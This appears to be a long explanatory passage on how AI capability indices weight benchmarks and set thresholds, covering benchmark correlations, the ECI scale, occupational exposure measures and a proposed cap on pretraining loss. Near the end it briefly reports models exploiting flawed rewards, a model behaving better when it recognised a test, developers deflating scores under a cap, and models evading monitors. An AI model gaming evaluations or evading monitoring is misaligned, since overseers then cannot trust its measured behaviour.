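The variance of the index is the average of these covariances over all n benchmarks, so it is the same number. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the index leaves its square root:

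correlation = √((1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12) = √0.8075 = 0.90.

Putting all the weight on one of the twelve benchmarks would therefore rank the models much as weighting all twelve equally would. Less extreme weightings would agree with equal weighting even more closely. By the same reasoning, the average of the four work benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.95 with the average of the other eight. If the benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.2 with one another, the correlation between the two averages would be 0.58.

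High correlations between benchmarks make the choice of weights unimportant mainly when models' scores are far apart. If scores are normally distributed, a model that leads another on the eight-benchmark average by one standard deviation of a single benchmark has less than a 1% chance of trailing on the four work benchmarks. If its lead is only a fifth of a standard deviation, the chance is 31%. Buyers and journalists usually compare the few best models, whose scores are close enough that the weights can easily decide the order, as they did for Astra and Fable 5.1.

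The invented systems P and Q are an extreme case. P is ahead at desk work and Q everywhere else, so their ranking depends entirely on the weights. If most real systems differed in this way, the average correlation between benchmark scores would be far below 0.79.

### One ability, or many improving at once

In Zhu's data, one component, the weighted sum of the twelve benchmarks that varies most from model to model, accounts for 79.4% of the total variance in scores. This nearly restates the 0.79 correlation, since twelve benchmarks that all had that correlation with one another would give (1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12, or 81%. The second component was smaller than random data of the same size would often produce. The work benchmarks didn't form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

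Researchers call the dominant dimension a general factor, a term from the study of human intelligence, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Among AI systems, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The drop grew to 24 points when each model counted once instead of once per reasoning setting. Benchmarks probably agree less about models released in the same month than 0.79 suggests.

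Zhu also tested whether using a single number loses useful information. For each work benchmark, Zhu predicted models' scores from the other eleven benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors that can differ from one another. With linear methods, which fitted best, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 of the benchmark's variance (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to paid work.

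The result reversed under two methods built from decision trees, where adding the factors raised the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear result is more credible, because the tree methods predicted worse even without the factors and 96 configurations are few for such methods. But the linear gain is small and depends on the method, so the safer conclusion is that one index captures most of what separates the models, and that a builder who publishes only the index throws away a little information. Even the plain average was typically off by nearly half a standard deviation when it predicted a single work benchmark, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

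The general factor looked weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider mix of tests. The first principal component explains only about half of the variance. If twelve equally correlated benchmarks had a first component that small, each pair would correlate at 0.45, and the four-benchmark and eight-benchmark indices from the earlier example would correlate at 0.82 instead of 0.95.

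After accounting for the general factor, Epoch found one more component, of borderline statistical significance. Models rank high on it if they are good at operating computers and completing long tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

The Claudiness component hints at what causes the general factor. Epoch describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, and Zhu notes that strong correlations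 fit both one capability and several that improve together. Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

### The same order with different distances

Two indices can rank models in the same order and still disagree about the distances between them. Zhu's price study found a large effect of this kind. It measured how fast the price of AI fell between January 2025 and July 2026 for a constant level of capability, using a scale that Zhu fitted to benchmark scores with a logistic curve, much as Epoch does. Ten benchmarks tie the older models to the newer ones. Six of those ten behaved differently for models from different years, as they might if their questions had leaked into training data. Zhu refitted the scale without the six, and the ranking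 of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The rate at which prices fell changed a lot:

| How the study treats error in the capability estimates | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 59% | 32% |
| Pulls uncertain estimates toward the average | 53% | 30% |
| Draws many plausible values for each model | 40% | 29% |

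Zhu reports the rates in logarithms, which makes the first two rows drops of 0.51 and 0.40 a year. In Zhu's leaderboard study, the shift is 0.49. The last row, the method Zhu had chosen in advance, shows a drop of only 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. That method is known to weaken the measured link between capability and price, so it would tend to hide such a shift.

The price index depends on the distances between models because it includes a value for each improvement. This value is the number of units of capability gained, multiplied by an estimate of how much more sellers charge for each extra unit. When Zhu dropped the six benchmarks, the average gain hardly changed, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the extra price per standard deviation fell by half because the remaining benchmarks spaced the models differently. The leak itself is less certain, since models from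 different years also differ in other ways. That hardly matters to someone building an index, because the choice of benchmarks changed the answer either way. A test that only checked whether other weights gave the same ranking would have missed the change.

### What the curve assumes

Much of the spacing on the ECI scale comes from the logistic curve rather than from the data. On a single benchmark, the curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. On a straight line, the rise from 88% to 95% would count for less than a third as much as the rise from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. The data therefore gave no reason to prefer either one, even though the two give different estimates of how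 much a model improves when it gets the last few questions right.

The problem remains even if the logistic curve fits perfectly. Take every capability and difficulty on the ECI scale and replace it with a new number,

H = 2^(ECI ÷ 5),

which doubles with every five points. Rewriting the formula in terms of H leaves the expected score of every model on every benchmark exactly as it was, so no benchmark result could ever show which scale is right. The choice of five points isn't arbitrary either. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

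On the ECI scale, GPT-5 (150) is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-6 Astra (166) is only 16 points above GPT-5. On the H scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 1, GPT-5 is at 16 and Astra at about 147, so the later step is almost nine times as large as the earlier one. Epoch says the ECI scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. This is a convention that the benchmark scores can't confirm, though it may match many people's impressions.

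The same doubt applies to claims that AI progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' yearly gain on their scale rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in spring 2024. On a scale like H, progress would have been accelerating all along, even in years when the ECI rose at a steady rate. Ho and colleagues' test also falsely detected acceleration in 38% of simulated histories in which progress was constant, so it is more useful for identifying possible accelerations than for confirming them.

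A rule such as "no more capable than GPT-6 Astra" would give the same result however the scale is stretched, as long as the benchmarks stay the same.

### Work that no benchmark covers

Even if models do well or badly across all benchmarks together, a high index does not necessarily mean that a model is good at work nobody has tested. A correlation depends on how models compare with each other, not on how high their scores are. Suppose five successive models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% in software, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% at repairing boilers. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, so software scores would perfectly predict which model is best at repairing boilers, but that model would still fail 95% of the time.

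A weakness that all models share is even harder to see. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model scores zero on a test, the test doesn't correlate with anything and can't be used to distinguish between models in the ECI. The fit would assign it a very high difficulty and barely change the models' values. In an equal-weight index, every model would lose that test's full share of the total.

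The evidence about the general factor comes only from tasks people thought worth testing. If the factor reflects something deep about capability, a model that improves on all of these tasks should improve at other work as well. It may not if the factor exists only because developers focus on the abilities that customers want and benchmarks measure. Few benchmarks cover managing people or caring for patients, so the two explanations would differ most in what they predict for such work, where there is also the least data to choose between them.

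Direct tests on new work are more informative. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of the ECI. The tasks come from a single research organization with its own idea of a good employee, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform as accountants or nurses. But it shows that models with the highest general scores available can still produce work an employer would not accept.

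Epoch proposes a broader check: finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and seeing whether results on it follow the general factor. A strong correlation would favor the deep explanation, although judging whether the models were any good would still require looking at the scores themselves. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, so the unusual tests people hear about are a poor sample of the work that remains untested.

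## Setting the threshold

The weights matter most when the threshold is somewhere in the middle. A claim that a system can do "most" jobs depends on how much weight the failed jobs have. Weights don't affect claims about all jobs or none, as long as every job has some weight. A single failure refutes a developer's claim that a system can do every job, whether the failed job has 40% of the weight or a tenth of a percent, and a single success refutes a skeptic's claim that the system can't do any.

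The invented economy has only five job groups, so we can check every case. If a system either can or can't do each group's work, there are 32 possible combinations. At a threshold of 50%, headcount and wage-bill weights give opposite results for six of them. That number falls to three at 75%, two at 90% and zero at 100%.

Requiring a system to do all tasks removes the need for weights, but the result then depends on which tasks are on the list. If a system can do all 1,000 tasks and an editor adds one that it can't do, it fails, whereas an equally weighted average would drop by only about 0.1 percentage points. Google DeepMind's comparison with the median person on all ten mental faculties also needs no weights, but adding an eleventh faculty could reverse the result.

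### How well and how much

A claim that an AI "can do most jobs" contains two cut-offs. The first, the bar, is how well the system must do a job for that job to count. The second is the share of jobs that must count. Wan and colleagues' figure of 46.6% of occupations depends on cut-offs of this kind, since an occupation counted only if AI saved at least a quarter of the time on at least half of its tasks.

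With wage-bill weights, these are the shares of work on which P and Q reach different bars:

| Bar | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 52% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 52% | 76% |
| 0.60 | 52% | 35% |
| 0.70 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 35% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0% |

If "most" means at least half, P passes with any bar up to 0.7 and fails at 0.75, because its score in management and law is below that. Q passes with any bar up to 0.5. Someone selling P could truthfully say that it does most paid work to a standard of 0.7, and someone selling Q could truthfully say that it does three quarters of paid work to a standard of 0.5.

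Using a bar makes the verdict much more sensitive to the weights. Switching from wage-bill weights to headcount weights lowers P's average by only about 7 points, but it lowers the highest bar at which P can do at least half of the work from 0.7 to 0.3.

It also makes the verdict sensitive to small errors in the scores. If P's score in management and law fell from 0.70 to 0.69, its average would drop by 0.16 percentage points, but the share of work that meets a bar of 0.7 would drop by 16 percentage points. Real tests can't measure scores that precisely. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and a system that succeeds on 70% of such tasks in the long run has a 28% chance of getting at least 23 of the 30 right, enough to clear a bar of 0.75.

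An average seems to avoid the choice of a bar, but it amounts to using every bar at once. For scores between 0 and 1,

Σ w × s = the share of work at or above the bar, averaged over all bars from 0 to 1.

For P, all of the work is above any bar up to 0.1, 75.8% is above any bar from there to 0.3, and so on:

0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 75.8% + 0.4 × 51.6% + 0.1 × 35.5% + 0.1 × 19.4% = 51.3%.

The arithmetic mean weights a threshold of 0.05, which a nearly useless system can meet, the same as a threshold of 0.95. This equal weighting is hard to defend if the claim is that AI could replace the people who do the work, since an employer would want a threshold close to 1. It is more reasonable if the claim is about how much AI could help them.

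### How economists count the poor

Economists who measure poverty face the same two choices, because a household can be badly off in some ways and not in others. Sabina Alkire and James Foster published the best-known solution in 2011. Their method applies a separate cut-off to each kind of deprivation, such as having no electricity or having a child out of school. It then adds up the weights of a household's deprivations and counts the household as poor if the total reaches a second cut-off.

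The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses this method, has ten indicators and a second cut-off of one third. Malnutrition and missed schooling each have a weight of one sixth, while electricity, water, sanitation, housing and cooking fuel each have one eighteenth. A household with a malnourished member and a child out of school therefore counts as poor, while a household that lacks only the other five does not, because its deprivations add up to 28%.

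Here too, the weights don't matter at the extremes. If a household counts as poor when it has any one deprivation, or only when it has all ten, any positive weights produce the same list of poor households.

An AI index built this way would need only a pass or fail for each job. This would avoid the doubts about distances between scores, but the index wouldn't reflect any improvement that didn't turn a fail into a pass.

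The publishers of the poverty index also report how many people are in severe poverty, meaning those whose deprivations add up to at least half. Readers can then see how much the count depends on the second cut-off. An AI developer could just as easily publish a table like the one for P and Q instead of a single percentage.

### A cut-off on how often people use AI

Some indices use evidence of what people do with AI instead of test scores, and they need cut-offs too. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analyzed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. They used a language model to identify which of O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities each conversation involved. A conversation that involved three activities counted as a third of a conversation for each, and an activity's share of usage is its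 share of the total.

An occupation's score is then

Σ importance × completion rate × scope share,

where the sum includes only activities with at least 0.05% of usage. The completion rate is the share of conversations in which the AI finished what the user wanted, according to another language model. The scope share is the share of conversations in which the AI showed that it could do at least a "moderate" part of the activity, so it contains a cut-off of its own.

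Suppose AI completes 80% of the conversations about some activity, and half of them reach moderate scope. The activity contributes 0.4 times its importance if it makes up 0.06% of usage, but nothing if it makes up 0.04%.

Tomlinson and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.05% because that left the fewest occupations with none or all of their activities above it. This spreads the occupations out, which is sensible for ranking them. Other cut-offs barely change the ranking but change the scores a lot, and Tomlinson and colleagues warn that comparisons between occupations mean more than absolute scores.

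A claim that AI applies to at least half of most people's work could be true with one cut-off and false with another, based on the same conversations. Shares of usage add up to 100%, so with a cut-off of 1%, at most 100 of the 332 activities could count, however good AI became at all of them. With a cut-off of 0.01%, an activity would need the equivalent of only ten conversations in the main sample of about 100,000. If each activity in an occupation had between 0.02% and 0.8% of usage, none would count at 1% and all would count at 0.01%.

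The cut-off also affects the trend. Scores rose over the nine months, mainly because people used AI for more varied tasks. As usage spreads out, more activities pass the 0.05% cut-off, so an occupation's score can rise even if AI hasn't improved.

### Credit for software nobody has built

Measures of exposure define a task as exposed only if AI saves at least half the time it takes, so a task with a 49% saving does not count. They also need a rule for tasks on which AI could save that much time only with additional software.

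The exposure ratings that Eloundou and colleagues obtained from GPT-4 in 2023 give such tasks half credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in the same categories and then varied the credit. An occupation's exposure is

direct share + δ × conditional share.

The direct share is the part of working time spent on tasks that a general AI system could speed up enough by itself. The conditional share is the part spent on tasks that also require extra software, integration with a company's systems or the ability to interpret images. The credit δ can be anything from 0 to 1.

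Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings to fit data on how people use Claude. The adjusted index counts fewer workers as exposed than the 2023 ratings do when conditional tasks get half credit, but more when those tasks get no credit.

Suppose, for example, that the old ratings put 20% of work in the direct category and 40% in the conditional one, and the new ratings put 30% and 10% there. If conditional work gets half credit, exposure falls from 40% to 35%. If it gets no credit, exposure rises from 20% to 30%. Both sets of ratings give the same exposure when δ is one third, so people will conclude that exposure has risen if they choose a credit below that and fallen if they choose one above it.

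The newer ratings also assume a more capable system, one that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software. Some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 probably don't need it now, so they would move from the conditional category to the direct one.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give a task that requires nonexistent software. That seems right for δ in general, but we can choose a value once we specify what we are claiming about AI. If the claim is about what AI can do today, the task should get no credit. If it is about what today's models could do once companies have built the software around them, the task should get full credit. Half credit fits neither claim, although it may be a fair guess about the next few years.

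Giving conditional tasks half credit can also determine whether an occupation passes a 50% threshold. The 2023 ratings put general pediatricians at 48%. If half of that score came from conditional tasks, raising their credit from 0.50 to 0.55 would increase the score to 50.4%.

In the data on Claude usage, a task counts as used only if it has at least 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic. Relative to the average item on each list, this cut-off is almost three times as strict as the 0.05% for Copilot, although the percentage is only a twentieth as large. This is because Anthropic divides its traffic among nearly 19,000 tasks, while the Copilot data use 332 activities. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have any measured use.

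A task must also have a score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 ratings. Conditional tasks have a score of exactly 0.5, so they qualify. If Eloundou and colleagues had given them 0.49 instead, none would count as used, however often people used Claude for them.

The adjustment to Claude usage changes who counts as exposed as well as how many. It moves exposure toward better-paid occupations, especially legal, financial and analytical ones. Giving the models news reports, research and facts about the workplace before they rate a task has a similar but smaller effect. Because the usage data come from one company's customers, Mouchel and colleagues also publish a version without the adjustment. With Copilot data, Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between an occupation's score and its pay. A government deciding whether to spend retraining money on lawyers or clerks should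 probably look at all three sets of results.

### Loss as a limit on development

A threshold can also determine when a laboratory should stop, as in Pachocki's proposal for common limits. Its main measure would be perplexity or, equivalently, pretraining loss.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p,

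where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order.

The choice of text used to measure loss sets the weights. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI uses a fixed set of material that it takes from its own codebase and keeps out of training. OpenAI's published figures therefore give all the weight to one company's code.

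Suppose model A has a loss of 0.75 on code and 2.40 on prose, and model B has 0.80 and 2.30. A is better on code alone, but B is better once prose makes up more than a third of the text. On an even mixture, B's loss is 1.55 and A's is 1.575. To set a common limit on loss, the laboratories would have to agree on which text to measure it on, and each would have a reason to prefer text like its own.

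Setting a limit on average loss also requires agreement on what to divide the total loss by. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one model's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 900 longer tokens, its average is 1.00. A rule that stops models with an average below 0.95 would stop the first and allow the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this problem among the main obstacles to comparing developers. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this particular difference.

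Even on an agreed text, the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity favors the more confident of two models only if that model is also sufficiently more accurate. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on eight questions and 40% on two, so it gets eight right, and its loss is 0.59. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% on nine questions and 0.1% on one. It gets nine right, but its loss is 0.69 because it was so confident in its one wrong answer.

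### Which model a cap would stop

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. To support this, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.

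| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out that the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Within each company, though, loss and the index rank some models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's internal model from August also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a lower index score.

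Caps placed between these models would stop different ones:

| Hypothetical cap | Stops | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI loss no lower than 0.89 | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
| Index no higher than 140 | o3 | GPT-4.5 |
| Anthropic loss no lower than 0.240 | August internal model | Opus 5.5 |
| Index no higher than 177 | Opus 5.5 | August internal model |

The OpenAI pair is much stronger evidence. The two Anthropic models differ by only 0.005 in loss and 1.6 points on the index, so measurement error could easily account for their order. The OpenAI pair's 12-point gap is hard to explain that way, especially as o1 also beats GPT-4.5.

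The effect is larger over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly all the progress in reasoning models during that time.

Anthropic's index also depends on choices about benchmarks and weights. Anthropic adapted the method behind Epoch AI's public index, which derives weights from a statistical fit to benchmark results, and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's scale and 164 on Epoch's, so it would fall under a cap of 170 only on Epoch's scale.

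According to 机器之心, Anthropic also tests Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Neither problem affects the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 much, since both are OpenAI models and the gap is large. But OpenAI could reasonably object to a shared limit based on tests that Anthropic chose and nobody else can inspect, just as Anthropic could object to one based on OpenAI's code.

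### The case for loss

Pachocki argues that most of a modern AI model's abilities come from training one predictor on an enormous amount of text, and that the other techniques mostly make use of the resulting intelligence. If so, measuring the predictor gets closer to the source of new abilities than any list of tasks can.

Loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A threshold on the Intelligence Index would have needed revision several times in 2026 alone, whereas a threshold on loss could stay the same for years if it were measured on the same text. However, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for an earlier change in how its models divide text into tokens.

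Another advantage of loss is that a laboratory can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model can act as an agent. Loss may be an early sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

The best argument for a threshold based on loss may be the comparison with computing power. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training as a threshold for their rules on frontier models. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A model can stay below this threshold because its developer has found a more efficient way to train it. A threshold based on loss would catch such a model, since better training lowers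 the loss regardless of how much computing power it uses.

The speed of recent progress makes early warning more valuable but also makes a cap harder to set. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. From GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would take nearly three years to reach a cap of 0.70 at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Capability indices haven't sped up nearly as much, so a loss cap doesn't correspond to a fixed level of capability. Some of the acceleration may also come from measurement error, because OpenAI's test set is small.

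Kaplan's most useful point, as Faisal reports it, is that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its likely capability but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be too if it has had a lot of reinforcement learning. Loss therefore works well as an alarm but poorly as proof that a model is still below a dangerous level, which a laboratory needs before it decides to continue.

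### What a cap would encourage

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a loss limit. People usually game a benchmark to make a model look better, but under a limit they would want it to look worse. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective. Either change could raise the loss and leave the finished model just as good. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so the developer would lose no sales. To get a worse score on a broad set of capability tests, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

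The second half of that argument is too optimistic. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, varied enormously with its reasoning setting and the software around it. A developer who wanted a low score could choose an unhelpful setup without lying. The temptation would be greatest for internal models, which have no paying customers. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with employee-like access, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to this. These evaluators could choose the setup themselves. They could also spot many of the tricks for raising loss, so their presence would weaken Kaplan's objection to a loss cap.

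The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because heavy optimization teaches a model to exploit any flaw in how it is rewarded. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores (lower is better) for four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Four models from one company are a small sample. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may have improved its behavior.

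However, a loss cap could keep models easier to monitor, since OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. Neither company has shown which danger is larger, so the claim that a loss cap would make AI less safe is plausible but unproven.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Averaging these measures would again require choosing weights, and a model that was very good at evading monitors could stay under the limit by scoring low on the others. A rule that stops a model when it crosses any one limit needs no weights, for the same reason that "all tasks" needs none. With the first two caps in the table, that rule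 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3, while a rule that required a model to cross both caps would have stopped neither.

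## Testing whether a verdict survives other reasonable weights

Someone who reads that an AI can do "most" work usually can't tell whether other weights would have given a different answer. The builder of the index can find out with a spreadsheet:

1. State the claim in words, including the threshold.
2. List the weightings that somebody could defend for that claim, with a reason for each.
3. Calculate the index with each of them.
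4. Report the lowest and the highest result.
5. Find the *flip point*, the smallest change of weights that reverses the verdict.

Suppose the claim is that a system can do at least half of the work in the invented economy, and the weights on the list are task count, wage bill and headcount. P's index ranges from 44.5% to 65%, so its verdict depends on the weights. Q's index ranges from 50.5% to 54.5%, so Q passes with all three and its verdict is robust.

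Q's verdict is robust only to the weightings on the list, though. Weighting jobs by hours gave Q 49.9%, and weighting them by output gave it 49.0%, so the verdict would no longer be robust if the builder added either weighting. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the list of weightings tested.

### Mixtures of weightings

A reader might say that half headcount and half wage bill would be reasonable too. There are infinitely many such mixtures, but nobody has to check them one by one. If a mixture gives a share m to weighting A and the rest to weighting B, the index is

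When an index is a weighted sum of scores s, mixing two sets of weights, with share m for set A and 1 − m for set B, gives the same mix of the two indexes: Σ (m × wᴬ + (1 − m) × wᴮ) × s = m × (index with A) + (1 − m) × (index with B).

This is a weighted average of two indices, so it lies between them. The same holds for three or more weightings. It also holds for the geometric mean, because the index for a mixture is then a weighted geometric mean of the separate indices. The range in step 4 therefore covers every mixture of the listed weightings.

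The formula also gives a flip point. P scores 44.5% by headcount and 6.8 points more by wage bill. If the wage bill has a share m of the mixture, P passes when

44.5% + m × 6.8% ≥ 50%,

which requires m to be at least 81%. Someone who thinks that both people and pay should count would have to count pay more than four times as heavily for P to pass.

### How much weight has to move

A builder may also want a flip point that doesn't depend on having a second weighting in mind. The fastest way to lower an index is to move weight from the job group with the best score to the one with the worst. Each point of weight moved this way lowers P's index by 0.8 points, because P scores 0.9 in software and 0.1 in trades and transport. It lowers Q's by only 0.2 points. So

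weight to move = distance from the threshold ÷ (best score − worst score).

| Weights | P's distance from 50% | Weight to move | Q's distance from 50% | Weight to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task count | +15.0 points | 18.8 points | +4.5 points | 22.5 points |
| Wage bill | +1.3 | 1.6 | +1.1 | 5.6 |
| Headcount | −5.5 | 6.9 | +0.5 | 2.5 |

Weighted by wage bill, P scores slightly further above the threshold than Q, but making Q fail takes shifting three and a half times as much weight as making P fail. Distance from the threshold is therefore a poor guide to robustness when one system's performance is more uneven than the other's.

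### Reweighting GPT-5's ten domains

The same procedure works on a published index. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted ten cognitive domains at 10% each and gave GPT-5 a total of 57%. Fourati, who used the 58% version of that total, described GPT-5 as past the halfway mark to human-level proficiency.

Suppose each domain may count for anything from 5% to 15%, as long as the weights still sum to 100%. GPT-5's total is highest when its five best domains have 15% each and its five worst have 5% each:

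Weighting the five highest scores at 15% each and the five lowest at 5% each gives a total of 0.15 × (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) + 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0) = 70.5%.

Swapping the two sets of weights gives the lowest total:

Suppose an AI is scored on ten abilities. It scores 100%, 100%, 90%, 70% and 60% on its five strongest, and 40%, 40%, 40%, 30% and 0% on the other five. If all ten count equally, its overall score is 57%. If each of the five strongest has a weight of 5% and each of the others 15%, the overall score falls to 0.05 × (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6) + 0.15 × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0) = 43.5%.

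With the 58% version, the total ranges from 45% to 71%. Either way, whether the total is "past halfway" depends on the weights. Even a narrower band of weights, from 7.4% to 12.6%, can lower the total to 50%.

These worst cases occur only when all five weak domains gain weight together. GPT-5 stays above 50% in about 99% of weightings drawn at random from the 5% to 15% band. But people don't choose weights at random. Someone who wants an AI colleague might reasonably care most about memory and sight, both of which are weak in GPT-5. If the three memory domains and visual processing get 15% each and the other six domains share the rest equally, GPT-5's total is 48%.

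Some other claims about GPT-5 are much safer:

| Claim | With weights of 5% to 15% | What it would take to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 is past halfway | True or false | Moving 7 points of weight from mathematics to memory storage |
| GPT-5 is below 100% | Always true | Putting all the weight on mathematics and on reading and writing |
| GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 | Always true | Nothing, though some weights produce a tie |

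The second claim holds because GPT-5 got full marks in only two of the ten domains. Any weight on the other eight keeps its total below 100%.

### When no weights can reverse a comparison

The claim about GPT-4 holds because GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain. Economists call this *dominance*, and it means that no weighted average can put GPT-5 behind. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that without dominance, some choice of weights always reverses the ranking, because all the weight can be put on a task where the higher-ranked system is behind.

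Dominance also doesn't require equal differences in score to be equal differences in capability, because it depends only on which system is ahead on each task. Squaring all the scores, or rescaling them in any other way that keeps their order, can't change that.

P and Q don't dominate each other, and neither do most pairs of leading models, so Foster and colleagues also measure partial robustness. Let A be the lead at the weights the builder chose, and B the largest lead the other side could have with any weights. Then

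robustness = A ÷ (A + B).

A verdict's robustness is the share of the total weight that somebody could reassign, in the way that most favors the trailing system, before the order reverses. Weighted by headcount, Q leads P by 6 points. P's largest possible lead is 30 points, in software, so the robustness is 6 ÷ (6 + 30), or 17%. Q stays ahead unless more than a sixth of the total weight is reassigned to software. Weighted by wage bill, P leads Q by 0.2 points, and the robustness is about half a percent.

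Foster and colleagues tried this on the Human Development Index for 2004, when it was still an arithmetic mean. Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Australia was ahead of Sweden in health, education and income, so its lead holds with any weights. Ireland was behind Canada in health, and its lead has a robustness of only 14%. Iceland led the United States by twice as much, but the United States had higher incomes, and the robustness of Iceland's lead was 28%.

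Of the pairwise comparisons among all 177 countries, 69.7% held whatever the weights. Among the top ten countries, only four of 45 comparisons did. People who compare AI systems are mostly interested in the top ten systems.

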